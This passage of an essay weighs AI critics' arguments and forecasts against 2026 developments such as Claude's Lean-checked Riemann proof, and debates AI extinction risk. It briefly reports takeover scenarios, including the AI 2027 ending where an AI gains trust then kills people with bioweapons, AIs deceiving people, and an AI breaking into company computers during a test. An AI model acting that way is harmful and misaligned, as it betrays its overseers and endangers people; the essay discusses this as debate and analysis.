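The title of Aaronson's post was ironic, as he explained in a note added after readers scolded him for insulting the models. Taking it literally helps show what Lean can't do. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and at each step Lean would accept ten different lines, only one of which leads to the proof. Lean doesn't identify that line, so a program that chose at random would face $10^{100}$ possible routes. These systems rely mostly on the network to choose good steps. Marcus describes Lean as a symbolic system for solving problems, which fits tools such as `ring` but not the kernel, which only checks what it receives.

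Claude must also have written most of the symbols, because Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16 and nobody can type 17 million lines in six weeks. Many of these lines state or apply rules that cover every number or function of a given kind, which Marcus's 1997 networks could not learn to do. A defender of the symbolic view could answer that Lean rejected the lines in which Claude applied a rule wrongly. The strength of that answer depends on how many such lines there were, and neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has published a count.

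In October 2026 the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen gave the connectionists' more basic reply, that using external symbols as tools was their own idea. In 1986 Rumelhart, McClelland and two colleagues suggested that people do long multiplication by writing it down, so that each step only requires them to recognize something familiar, such as 3 × 2. On this account a network that uses Lean resembles a person with pencil and paper, and its success doesn't show that thought itself consists of symbols and rules.

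The reply is a good one, but anyone who gives it concedes that the combination can do things the network can't do alone. Marcus can fairly claim to have recommended such combinations when many researchers hoped that larger networks would be enough. The Olympiad results count against the further claim that the networks in these combinations cannot reason.

### Human guidance and verifiable domains

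Marcus's other two arguments concern how much we can infer about AI in general from the Riemann proof. He wrote that Alpöge had guided Claude for months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have found the proof on its own. Alpöge's account supports the first claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he guided the work to the right starting point but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

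According to Maier, Alpöge also credits Claude with the decisive idea. An older proof of a related result uses polynomials with repeated zeros. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated zeros, and Claude proposed a way to imitate them. So Alpöge's guidance was important, but he did not just give Claude a plan to carry out.

Nobody has tested whether Claude could have done it alone. Other results needed far less help. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But Leech and colleagues say that the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure. The hardest results may therefore still take more than one prompt, whether the extra effort comes from people or from computing power. Alpöge's role counts against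 the claim that AGI has arrived, as Marcus says, but it doesn't support the symbolic view, because a mathematician's intuition is not symbolic machinery.

Marcus's argument about domains is stronger. Lean can check a proof, but no similar program can check a diagnosis or a business plan, so he doubts that the method will carry over to medicine, business or robotics. He compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which also changed little outside chess. The tests by METR and Epoch AI partly support him, since models do worse at work that no program can check.

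The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the October results cover most areas of mathematics. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation. Deep Blue was also closer to the symbolic tradition than to neural networks, because programmers wrote its search procedure and much of its chess knowledge by hand.

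Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the proof. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he expects its methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He and Marcus agree that reliable tests matter, and disagree mainly about how much important work can be tested that way. Such tests need not be symbolic. A laboratory can measure whether a new protein binds to its target without using formal logic, and a model could learn from the result. If progress stalls where answers are hard to check, the cause may therefore be too little feedback rather than the absence of symbolic methods.

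### Tests that would separate the two readings

The most useful experiment would test one model on a set of new problems with and without access to the proof checker Lean, using the same computing budget each time. When the model worked without access, it would translate its finished proofs into Lean, and researchers would use Lean only to mark them. If the model solved 40 of 100 problems with Lean and 35 without it, the network would be doing most of the reasoning, but if it solved only 3 without Lean, the checker would be essential.

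Even a fall to 3 would not show that the network lacks rules, because people also make mistakes in long proofs that they can't check. Other experiments would test the symbolic view more directly:

| Experiment | Would favour the symbolic view | Would favour the connectionist view |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model without any formal checker | It reasons much worse, even on short proofs | It reasons about as well |
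| Replace Lean with a second language model that looks for mistakes | Many wrong proofs get through | Nearly as few get through as with Lean |
| Give every definition in Mathlib a meaningless new name | The model can no longer apply the theorems | It applies them almost as well once it has read the definitions |

There is already a little evidence on the second experiment. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Language models can evidently find some errors in ordinary mathematical prose, but one draft doesn't show how many they miss.

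The third experiment comes closest to the original dispute. A system that has learned a rule about every object of a certain kind should be able to apply it whatever the object is called, whereas one that relies on familiar wording should fail. The experimenters would have to rename the definitions consistently and check that the model couldn't work out the old names from the library's structure.

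## How the critics' forecasts scored beside those of other experts

Gary Marcus has made more forecasts with dates than any other critic of language models. By his own published count, all seven of his main predictions for 2024 came true, as did 16 of the 17 he was most confident about for 2025. Others have scored him lower. Many of the predictions have little to do with whether neural networks can reason, so even a high score is weak evidence for his theory.

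### The wall, four years later

Marcus's March 2022 article in Nautilus, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was more guarded than its title. He wrote that deep learning "may already" be running into the limits of scaling. Researchers studying models larger than GPT-3 had found that extra size made them more fluent but began to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described a 2021 competition at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so players can't memorize the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1.

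Of the two weaknesses Marcus named, only untruthfulness has lasted. Reasoning has since improved greatly. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score on the FrontierMath problems rose from 2% to 24% with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, announced in December 2024, and reached about 41% a year later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts it at 94% by September 2026. Truthfulness has improved less evenly, and some leading models still guess at half or more of the questions they can't answer.

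He can defend himself in part by saying that he was criticizing the belief that more data and bigger networks would be enough, and much of the progress in reasoning came from a new kind of training. But a reasoning model is still a deep network that learns from examples, and he said that deep learning was hitting a wall.

### Seven predictions for 2024

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. In his newsletter post *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he called them all "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which few people outside OpenAI had been able to test. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described 2024 better.

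| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | Habryka, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | Right | 0.35 (he counted more than 20) |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Right, with a possible asterisk | 0 |
| Price wars | Right | 1 |
| Very little "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors | Right | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right | 0 |
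| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Right | 0.1 |
| Total | 7 | 3.25 |

Habryka conceded that a total of four, or at a stretch five, would not be crazy. The item about a massive advance matters most because it is the only one about how fast the technology would improve. Habryka considered reasoning models the biggest advance since the transformer. Marcus replied that almost everyone had expected GPT-5, that he had taken a risk by using it as his standard, and that it never came.

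Marcus deserves credit for his prediction about GPT-5, which did not appear in 2024, although a prediction market that January gave it a 76% chance of appearing before 2025. But he was wrong about progress, because his prediction treated the release of GPT-5 and a massive advance as the same thing. o1 also came out in 2024, and its improvement on GPT-4o in mathematics was a massive advance by most standards.

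They also disagreed about whether 2024 saw "modest lasting adoption". Habryka took the opposite of "modest" to be either almost no adoption or some of the fastest in American history, and he thought 2024 was clearly the latter. Marcus answered that many companies had tried AI, but that a trial isn't adoption. Both descriptions could fit the same companies. The phrase could also mean either modest adoption that lasts or wide adoption of which little lasts, and nobody could check the second meaning at the end of the year.

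Writing out the opposite of a forecast is a good way to expose this kind of vagueness, but it doesn't correct for how easy the forecast was. Marcus got full marks for predicting that models would still hallucinate, which few people doubted.

In the same review, Marcus conceded several older mistakes. He said he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding. He had also overstated the public's disillusionment with AI, and misinformation had done less harm than he feared. Some of his predictions outside this list came true, including a warning in December 2022 that chatbots would soon be associated with deaths.

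### The lists for 2025 and 2026

For 2025 Marcus made 25 predictions, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. This table groups 16 of the 17. (The other one repeated three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3.)

| High-confidence prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| No AGI | Right |
| No single system solves more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | Right |
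| Agents hyped but far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Mostly right |
| Unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors continue (three items) | Right, but almost impossible to get wrong |
| Few if any radiologists replaced | Right |
| Less than 10% of the workforce replaced | Right |
| Modest or no profits from AI models | Right for most companies |
| Driverless cars limited to some cities, and no humanoid robot with much understanding of its surroundings (two items) | Right |
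| Little US regulation, weak safety institutes, copyright lawsuits, high power use, and OpenAI showing products long before release (five items) | Broadly right, but not about what networks can learn |

The result on agents depends on whether the standard is impressive performance or reliability. By the end of 2025, the best model could complete software tasks that take an expert about five hours, but only about half the time. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on LessWrong, marked the prediction about the ten tasks correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an August 2026 report that AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them.

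Marcus counted 16 of the 17 as correct, without naming the exception. In 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, he said in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* that scaling had run out and that all 25 of his predictions still seemed on track. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 release. Press coverage in the middle of that year also favoured Marcus. In *'It's almost tragic'*, a Fortune article, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote that the backlash against AI was validating what Marcus had been saying for years.

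In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. Todd reports that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". That was Marcus's most informative forecast that year, though it was not on the list. Ten months after Schmidt spoke, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The forecast is Marcus's clearest miss, because it had a date and concerned reasoning on new problems, where he expects networks to fail.

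His list for 2026 was shorter:

- **AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027.** This has held so far by the standard of his bet, although four academics argued in Nature in February that current models already qualify.
- **Household robots will be "all demo and very little product".** This has held. In September the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.
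- **Work on neurosymbolic AI and other new approaches will escalate.** This came true if a language model that uses a proof checker counts as neurosymbolic.
- **People will remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble.** This looks wrong, since by Marcus's own account Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion in 2026. But he had added that valuations might go up before they fell, so no rise in prices could refute him.
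- **The backlash against AI will grow and become an issue in the midterm elections.** This is a forecast about voters.

Finally, he predicted that this set of predictions would be less accurate than the previous year's because the field had become more open to new ideas. None of the predictions concerned mathematics, programming or science, where models improved most in 2026.

### Predictions that earn easy points

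A correct forecast deserves more credit if other people expected something else. Suppose that a forecaster gave probability $p$ to what happened, and that informed people in general gave it $q$. One common measure of the forecaster's advantage is

$$\text{gain} = \ln \frac{p}{q}$$

Marcus rarely gives probabilities, so this comparison assumes he was 90% sure of each item. He correctly predicted that models would still hallucinate, but if other people were 95% sure of it, he scores $\ln(0.90/0.95)$, or about −0.05. He gains about 1.32 for correctly predicting that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024, because the prediction market gave that only a 24% chance. A bad miss can outweigh that gain. If he meant a 1% chance when he called something "pure fantasy" and other people would have said 10%, he loses 2.30 when it happens.

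If each of his 17 predictions for 2025 had a 95% chance of coming true, anyone who made them would expect to get about 16 right.

Some of the predictions could hardly fail. Marcus predicted that hallucinations would "continue to haunt" AI, which a single well-known error would confirm. He could have tested his theory with a numerical prediction, such as that no model would get below a certain error rate on new questions.

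Marcus's financial predictions were risky enough to count as a test, but they test a theory about the AI business rather than about deep learning. In 2023 he argued that AI companies were all using similar methods and data, and so would end up in price wars with little profit. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), published on November 13, Marcus points out that prices are now lower, competition is stronger and profits remain elusive. His forecast about the business was good, but the price wars happened because many companies learned to build good models, so they aren't evidence that deep learning had stopped improving.

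In the same essay he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, and said that falling share prices looked like a bubble popping. Anthropic went public six days later. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. Neither the boom nor a crash would show whether networks need symbols.

The largest attempt to score Marcus has a different weakness, because language models did all the scoring and nobody checked their verdicts. Claude and ChatGPT judged 2,218 claims from 474 of his newsletter posts against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. The dataset's creator, davegoldblatt, reported in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* that Marcus did best when he was specific and technical. In a discussion copied on the site frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that having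 language models judge claims about language models was circular, and had no clean answer.

Repeating a correct claim also raises the count. The ChatGPT scoring used just 164 themes, so many of the claims must be nearly the same, and a newsletter that reports a new hallucination every week can be credited with a correct claim each time. One reader in the discussion suggested giving less credit to a true claim when its author uses it to support a false one. That would judge the whole argument more fairly, but it would be much harder to automate.

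### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is a much better test than his lists. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms on December 30, 2024. If AI systems can do at least 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can do fewer than 8, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks, slightly shortened, are:

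1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters without making anything up.
2. Do much the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of the length and quality of those in the New York Times, without obvious invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
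5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert, without just gluing together existing libraries.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

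The AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has attempted it. The systems can be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that an AI passes the proof task if it converts 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

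The stakes show more about Brundage's confidence than about Marcus's. If $p$ is the probability that AI manages eight tasks, the bet favours Brundage only when

$$2{,}000\,p > 20{,}000\,(1-p), \quad \text{so } p > \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

Marcus comes out ahead on average if he has more than a 9% chance of winning. Both bettors warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They have also promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the bet decides only the choice of charity.

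On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had still solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks.

By December that looks too low. Claude has formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and written a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, so it may well be able to handle the 20 papers, although nobody appears to have run that test. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar interactive puzzles suggests that it could also learn many new video games, which are more complicated. The judges might accept the mathematical results of 2026 as Nobel-calibre discoveries, but they would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much help to allow.

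Brundage could still lose easily. Suppose that no model writes a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay by the deadline. AI must then pass all eight other tasks. If each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of passing all eight would be

$$0.8^8 \approx 17\%$$

The real chance would be somewhat higher because the tasks aren't independent. A model that stopped inventing facts would do better on the tasks involving films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs. But Marcus would still win the bet if AI completed seven of the ten tasks, which is most of what he challenged it to do.

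### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Many other researchers shared Marcus's doubt that scale would be enough. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on language technology. Respondents split almost evenly on whether language models could understand language, and on whether solving the field's problems would require linguistic structure. Only about one in six thought that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically all of the field's important problems.

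Forecasters who gave numerical predictions also underestimated progress at that time. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reviews predictions of scores on two tests, one of mathematics contest problems and one of multiple-choice questions up to postgraduate level. In the first year, the actual scores were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had considered possible. The review adds that, anecdotally, experts had underestimated progress too.

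In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four AI questions, including that one, superforecasters assigned an average probability of about 10% to what actually happened, and specialists about 25%. But forecasters in the tournament overestimated the development of climate technology by 2024, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

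Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was also roughly right on tests of AI research and fairly close on tests of software engineering and computer use, but it was 20 points too low on cybersecurity.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters that supplied some of his data. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that if a leader said something would happen in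 six months, it took between six and 18 months.

Todd also underestimated the pace of progress, although he was more optimistic than most of the panel. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models passed that within months. He says he expected the faster progress of 2024 to slow partway towards the earlier trend, but it didn't. He also says he misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score may be close to reaching a high one.

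| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Happened in July 2025 |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Didn't happen |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Happened in 2026 |
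| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Missed the deadline |
| Marcus, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year are "pure fantasy" | AI solved a famous open problem within the year |

The LessWrong review of 2025 seems to contradict Todd, because it found that most of the forecasts it evaluated had overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) agrees with the review, as it marked only one of five settled forecasts as a hit. But both collect striking public statements, and people who make such statements about the next year usually expect a lot to happen. The LessWrong review acknowledges this selection effect. Panels that answer a fixed set of questions don't have this problem.

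Public statements and panel forecasts also cover different subjects. Public statements are often about AGI or replacing workers, and the people who made them were usually too optimistic. The panels' largest misses were on mathematics and programming tests, where they were too pessimistic. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

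AI 2027, the most detailed optimistic forecast, had mixed results. Published in April 2025, it is a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped to write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's real figure at about $65 billion.

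By these standards, the critics did not do clearly worse than superforecasters or AI researchers. Marcus doubted AI would do serious mathematics soon, but so did the superforecasters of 2022 and the median AI researcher two years later. He was more accurate than Musk or Amodei about AGI and jobs. The comparison is rough, though, because he seldom answered the same questions as the panels. A superforecaster's forecast of 2.3% receives a small penalty if the event doesn't happen and a large one if it does, but it is much harder to say how far off "pure fantasy" was, because the phrase gives no probability.

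Nobody can rank Noam Chomsky or Emily Bender in this way, because they made so few predictions that anyone could check.

### Were the critics outside their field?

If critics were wrong because they were judging matters outside their field, people with more engineering knowledge should have answered the same questions more accurately. Some evidence supports this. Specialists beat superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and in Todd's comparison AI experts beat superforecasters and company leaders were the most accurate. But most of the researchers surveyed in 2024 were wrong by almost three decades about mathematics, even though they had published at the top AI conferences.

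Those researchers knew how neural networks work. To foresee the results of 2026, they also needed to know how quickly models were improving through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and how much computing power companies were about to devote to it. A few companies held much of this evidence. In Ballantyne's terms, an expert needs both the skill to interpret the evidence and enough of it, and most academic AI researchers had too little evidence.

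Marcus had professional experience in machine learning. He founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and later the robotics company Robust AI. The charge of commenting outside one's field fits Chomsky better. He spent his career on the theory of grammar, and his claim that the predictions of machine learning would "always" be dubious required knowing what future training methods could do.

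Other forecasts required little knowledge of engineering. A psychologist or linguist could predict that models would keep making up facts, given careful testing and some understanding of why fluent text can be false. Marcus did well on forecasts of this kind. In his financial forecasts, he was right about competition but wrong about investors. Those forecasts required knowledge of markets, so a computer scientist would have had no obvious advantage.

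Engineers have also made forecasts outside their expertise. Few people knew more about deep learning than Geoffrey Hinton, but his failed 2016 forecast about radiologists also depended on what radiologists do. As Marcus pointed out in 2022, the systems of the time worked almost entirely from images and largely ignored the text describing a patient's history. Amodei's forecast about code was closer to his own field, since his company sells a model that writes it, but it still didn't come true by the date he gave.

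Company leaders' good record on benchmarks is also hard to interpret. They see unreleased models, which should help them forecast, but they also need to raise money, which gives them reason to sound optimistic. Either would make their forecasts look accurate when progress is fast, and it was very fast during the 18 months Todd studied. A slow period would distinguish knowledge from optimism, because leaders with real knowledge would lower their forecasts in time.

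Training in linguistics or cognitive science does not make someone a pessimist or a poor forecaster. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, who mostly come from these fields, seem to have been right in 2023 that reliable reasoning would take more than next-word prediction. Marcus drew on much of the same research about the mind but expected the missing part to be symbol manipulation.

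## Whether mistaken capability forecasts should count against views on AI risk

In September 2026 the possibility of AI causing human extinction became headline news. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces this largely to September 8, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. On September 20 Scott Alexander, who had argued with Marcus over GPT-3, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Alexander later complained that Pinker had repeatedly and wrongly doubted AI's progress. If that is a good reason to ignore Pinker on extinction, it might apply to other critics of language models too, although these scholars differ in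 their views of the danger.

### What the scholars fear

Pinker, who wrote the 1988 rebuttal of the past-tense network with Alan Prince, is the most dismissive of the risk of extinction from AI. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) reproduces an email in which he wrote that his 2018 book "evaluates and dismisses" the threat. He argued in the book that the usual scenarios require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

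*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains a fuller version of Pinker's argument and Aaronson's objections to it. Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". On this definition there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so he expected better and better gadgets but no all-powerful superintelligence. Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, but he gave the example of a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times as fast. Given the physics of 1904, he argued, it would discover special relativity in a few hours.

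Pinker replied that speed helps less than it seems, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each added element doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements, since $2^{10} \approx 1{,}000$. He also pointed out that scientists have to wait for experiments. If half the time on a project is spent thinking and half waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster shortens the project by only about half.

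Aaronson answered the point about searching by noting that a simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts. The point about experiments still holds for biology and much of physics, but not for pure mathematics, where AI made some of its most striking advances in 2026.

Pinker accepted that AI has dangers, such as mass unemployment and systems that deceive people. He expected each to need its own policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do. His position has changed little since. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate and repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. In November, he criticized the AI 2027 scenario, which Alexander helped to write, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). In one of the scenario's endings, an AI waits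 until people trust it and then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in 2030. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical account of the dispute, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker dismisses Alexander's estimate of a 25% to 30% chance of extinction as "moods with decimal points" and argues that AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is a form of insurance.

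Marcus thinks AI is already doing serious damage. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists fake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks that October, and says one can easily argue that generative AI has so far been a net detriment to society. His view on extinction is somewhere between Pinker's and Coxon's. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. But he found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting.

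In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and of utopia as two versions of the same hype, because both credit the machines with powers they don't have. In her February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) calls "AI" a marketing term. The harms she lists include environmental damage from data centres, exploited data workers, lost privacy and synthetic text that pollutes public information, but not extinction.

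Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studied analogy under Douglas Hofstadter, also opposed talk of extinction. In the Munk Debate of June 2023, she and Yann LeCun argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it. Mitchell considered the threat speculative and worried that focusing on it would distract from harms such as bias and disinformation.

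In *Science* in 2025, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and three colleagues argued that large models are "cultural and social technologies" rather than agents. In their view, the models let people use what other people know, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies do. This is only partly reassuring, since print and bureaucracy changed societies profoundly.

Unlike the other critics, who were calm about GPT-3's successors, Hofstadter was already terrified in 2022 of how powerful such systems would become, according to Aaronson. He shared the others' low opinion of GPT-3 itself and was more struck by its blunders than by its abilities.

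### Four premises

A judgment about catastrophe depends on at least four premises:

- **Capability:** how capable AI systems will become, and when.
- **Goals:** what the systems will pursue, and whether their developers intended it.
- **Use:** what people will do with the systems, and how far they will trust them.
- **Response:** whether companies and governments will correct problems in time.

The table shows which premises each view rests on. A dash means that the premise plays little part.

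| Scholar | Capability | Goals | Use | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | No all-purpose superintelligence | Builders supply them, and intelligence brings no lust for power | Sensible people test machines before relying on them | Policies and patches will work, as for other hazards |
| Bender and Hanna | Chatbots only manipulate word forms | – | Companies exploit workers and data, and readers trust the output too much | Companies profit from hype, so people should refuse their products |
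| Mitchell | The dangerous systems are speculative | – | Bias and disinformation are the pressing problems | Talk of extinction distracts from them |
| Gopnik and colleagues | – | Models are not agents | Models change how people share knowledge | – |
| Marcus | Progress is slower than companies claim | Agents don't reliably do what people want | Criminals and governments misuse the systems | Control and accountability are weak |
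| Hofstadter | AI may soon surpass people | – | – | – |

In 2023 Pinker complained that people who combine such premises begin with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Long chains of assumptions do make a conclusion less likely. If catastrophe requires four independent things to go wrong, and each has an even chance, the probability is $0.5^4 \approx 6\%$.

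But harmful goals and harmful use are alternative routes to catastrophe, because a system with no bad goals can still help someone who has them. Let $c$ be the chance that AI becomes capable enough, $g$ that it has catastrophic goals, $u$ that people put it to catastrophic use, and $f$ that institutions fail to prevent the result. If these are independent,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = c \times \left[1 - (1-g)(1-u)\right] \times f$$

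With even chances throughout, this gives about 19%, three times as much. (The even chances only illustrate the arithmetic.)

Anyone who dismisses the risk of catastrophe needs at least one factor in this product to be very small. Pinker gives reasons to think every factor is low, so he would still have an argument if one turned out to be high. Someone who says only that language models can't reason relies entirely on a low $c$.

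### The case for a discount

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) reviews Pinker's past doubts about language models. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid the kinds of blunders Marcus and Davis had found, partly because the models lacked a model of the world. In 2023 he noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Models have since improved enormously. Alexander expects the improvement to level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument that this will happen just below human ability.

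He also disputes Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't a quantity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. Likewise, the language models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts. This is good evidence that a model can become more generally intelligent. Pinker could reply that the pattern is loose, because models that prove famous theorems still do poorly at designing tests of AI systems. But a system can be dangerous without being good at everything.

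Alexander is less fair when he says Pinker seemed at every stage to find further improvement implausible. Asked whether larger models would avoid the blunders, Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He also admitted that deep learning had already refuted some of his intuitions. Still, he ruled out an existential threat partly because of his view of what AI could become, so his mistakes about its progress weaken that argument.

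Mistaken capability forecasts should count even more against arguments that depend on capability alone. If a chatbot only manipulates word forms, nobody needs to ask what it would do with access to a laboratory or a power grid. Agents now find flaws in software and operate computers, so the question needs an answer, and *The AI Con* can't answer it by calling the danger hype. The same applies to part of Mitchell's case. In 2023 it was fair to describe an AI breaking into a company's computers during a test as speculative, but this happened in 2026.

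Bender and Hanna's suspicion of the companies' motives is a separate argument. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to similar suspicions by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, so the fear isn't confined to companies selling AI.

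But anyone who discounts the critics' views on risk because of their bad forecasts should also discount those of worried researchers who forecast badly. AI researchers surveyed in late 2024 predicted that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics about three decades later than it did. Like Pinker, they underestimated AI progress, but many of them were far more worried about AI risk than he was.

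### What a failed forecast leaves standing

Some of the critics' arguments rest on what they know about people, and a machine proving a theorem has little bearing on those arguments. Pinker, who has studied the evolution of the mind for decades, argues that natural selection gave humans their desire for power and status, so an intelligent machine need not have it. Nothing in AI's recent progress refutes this claim.

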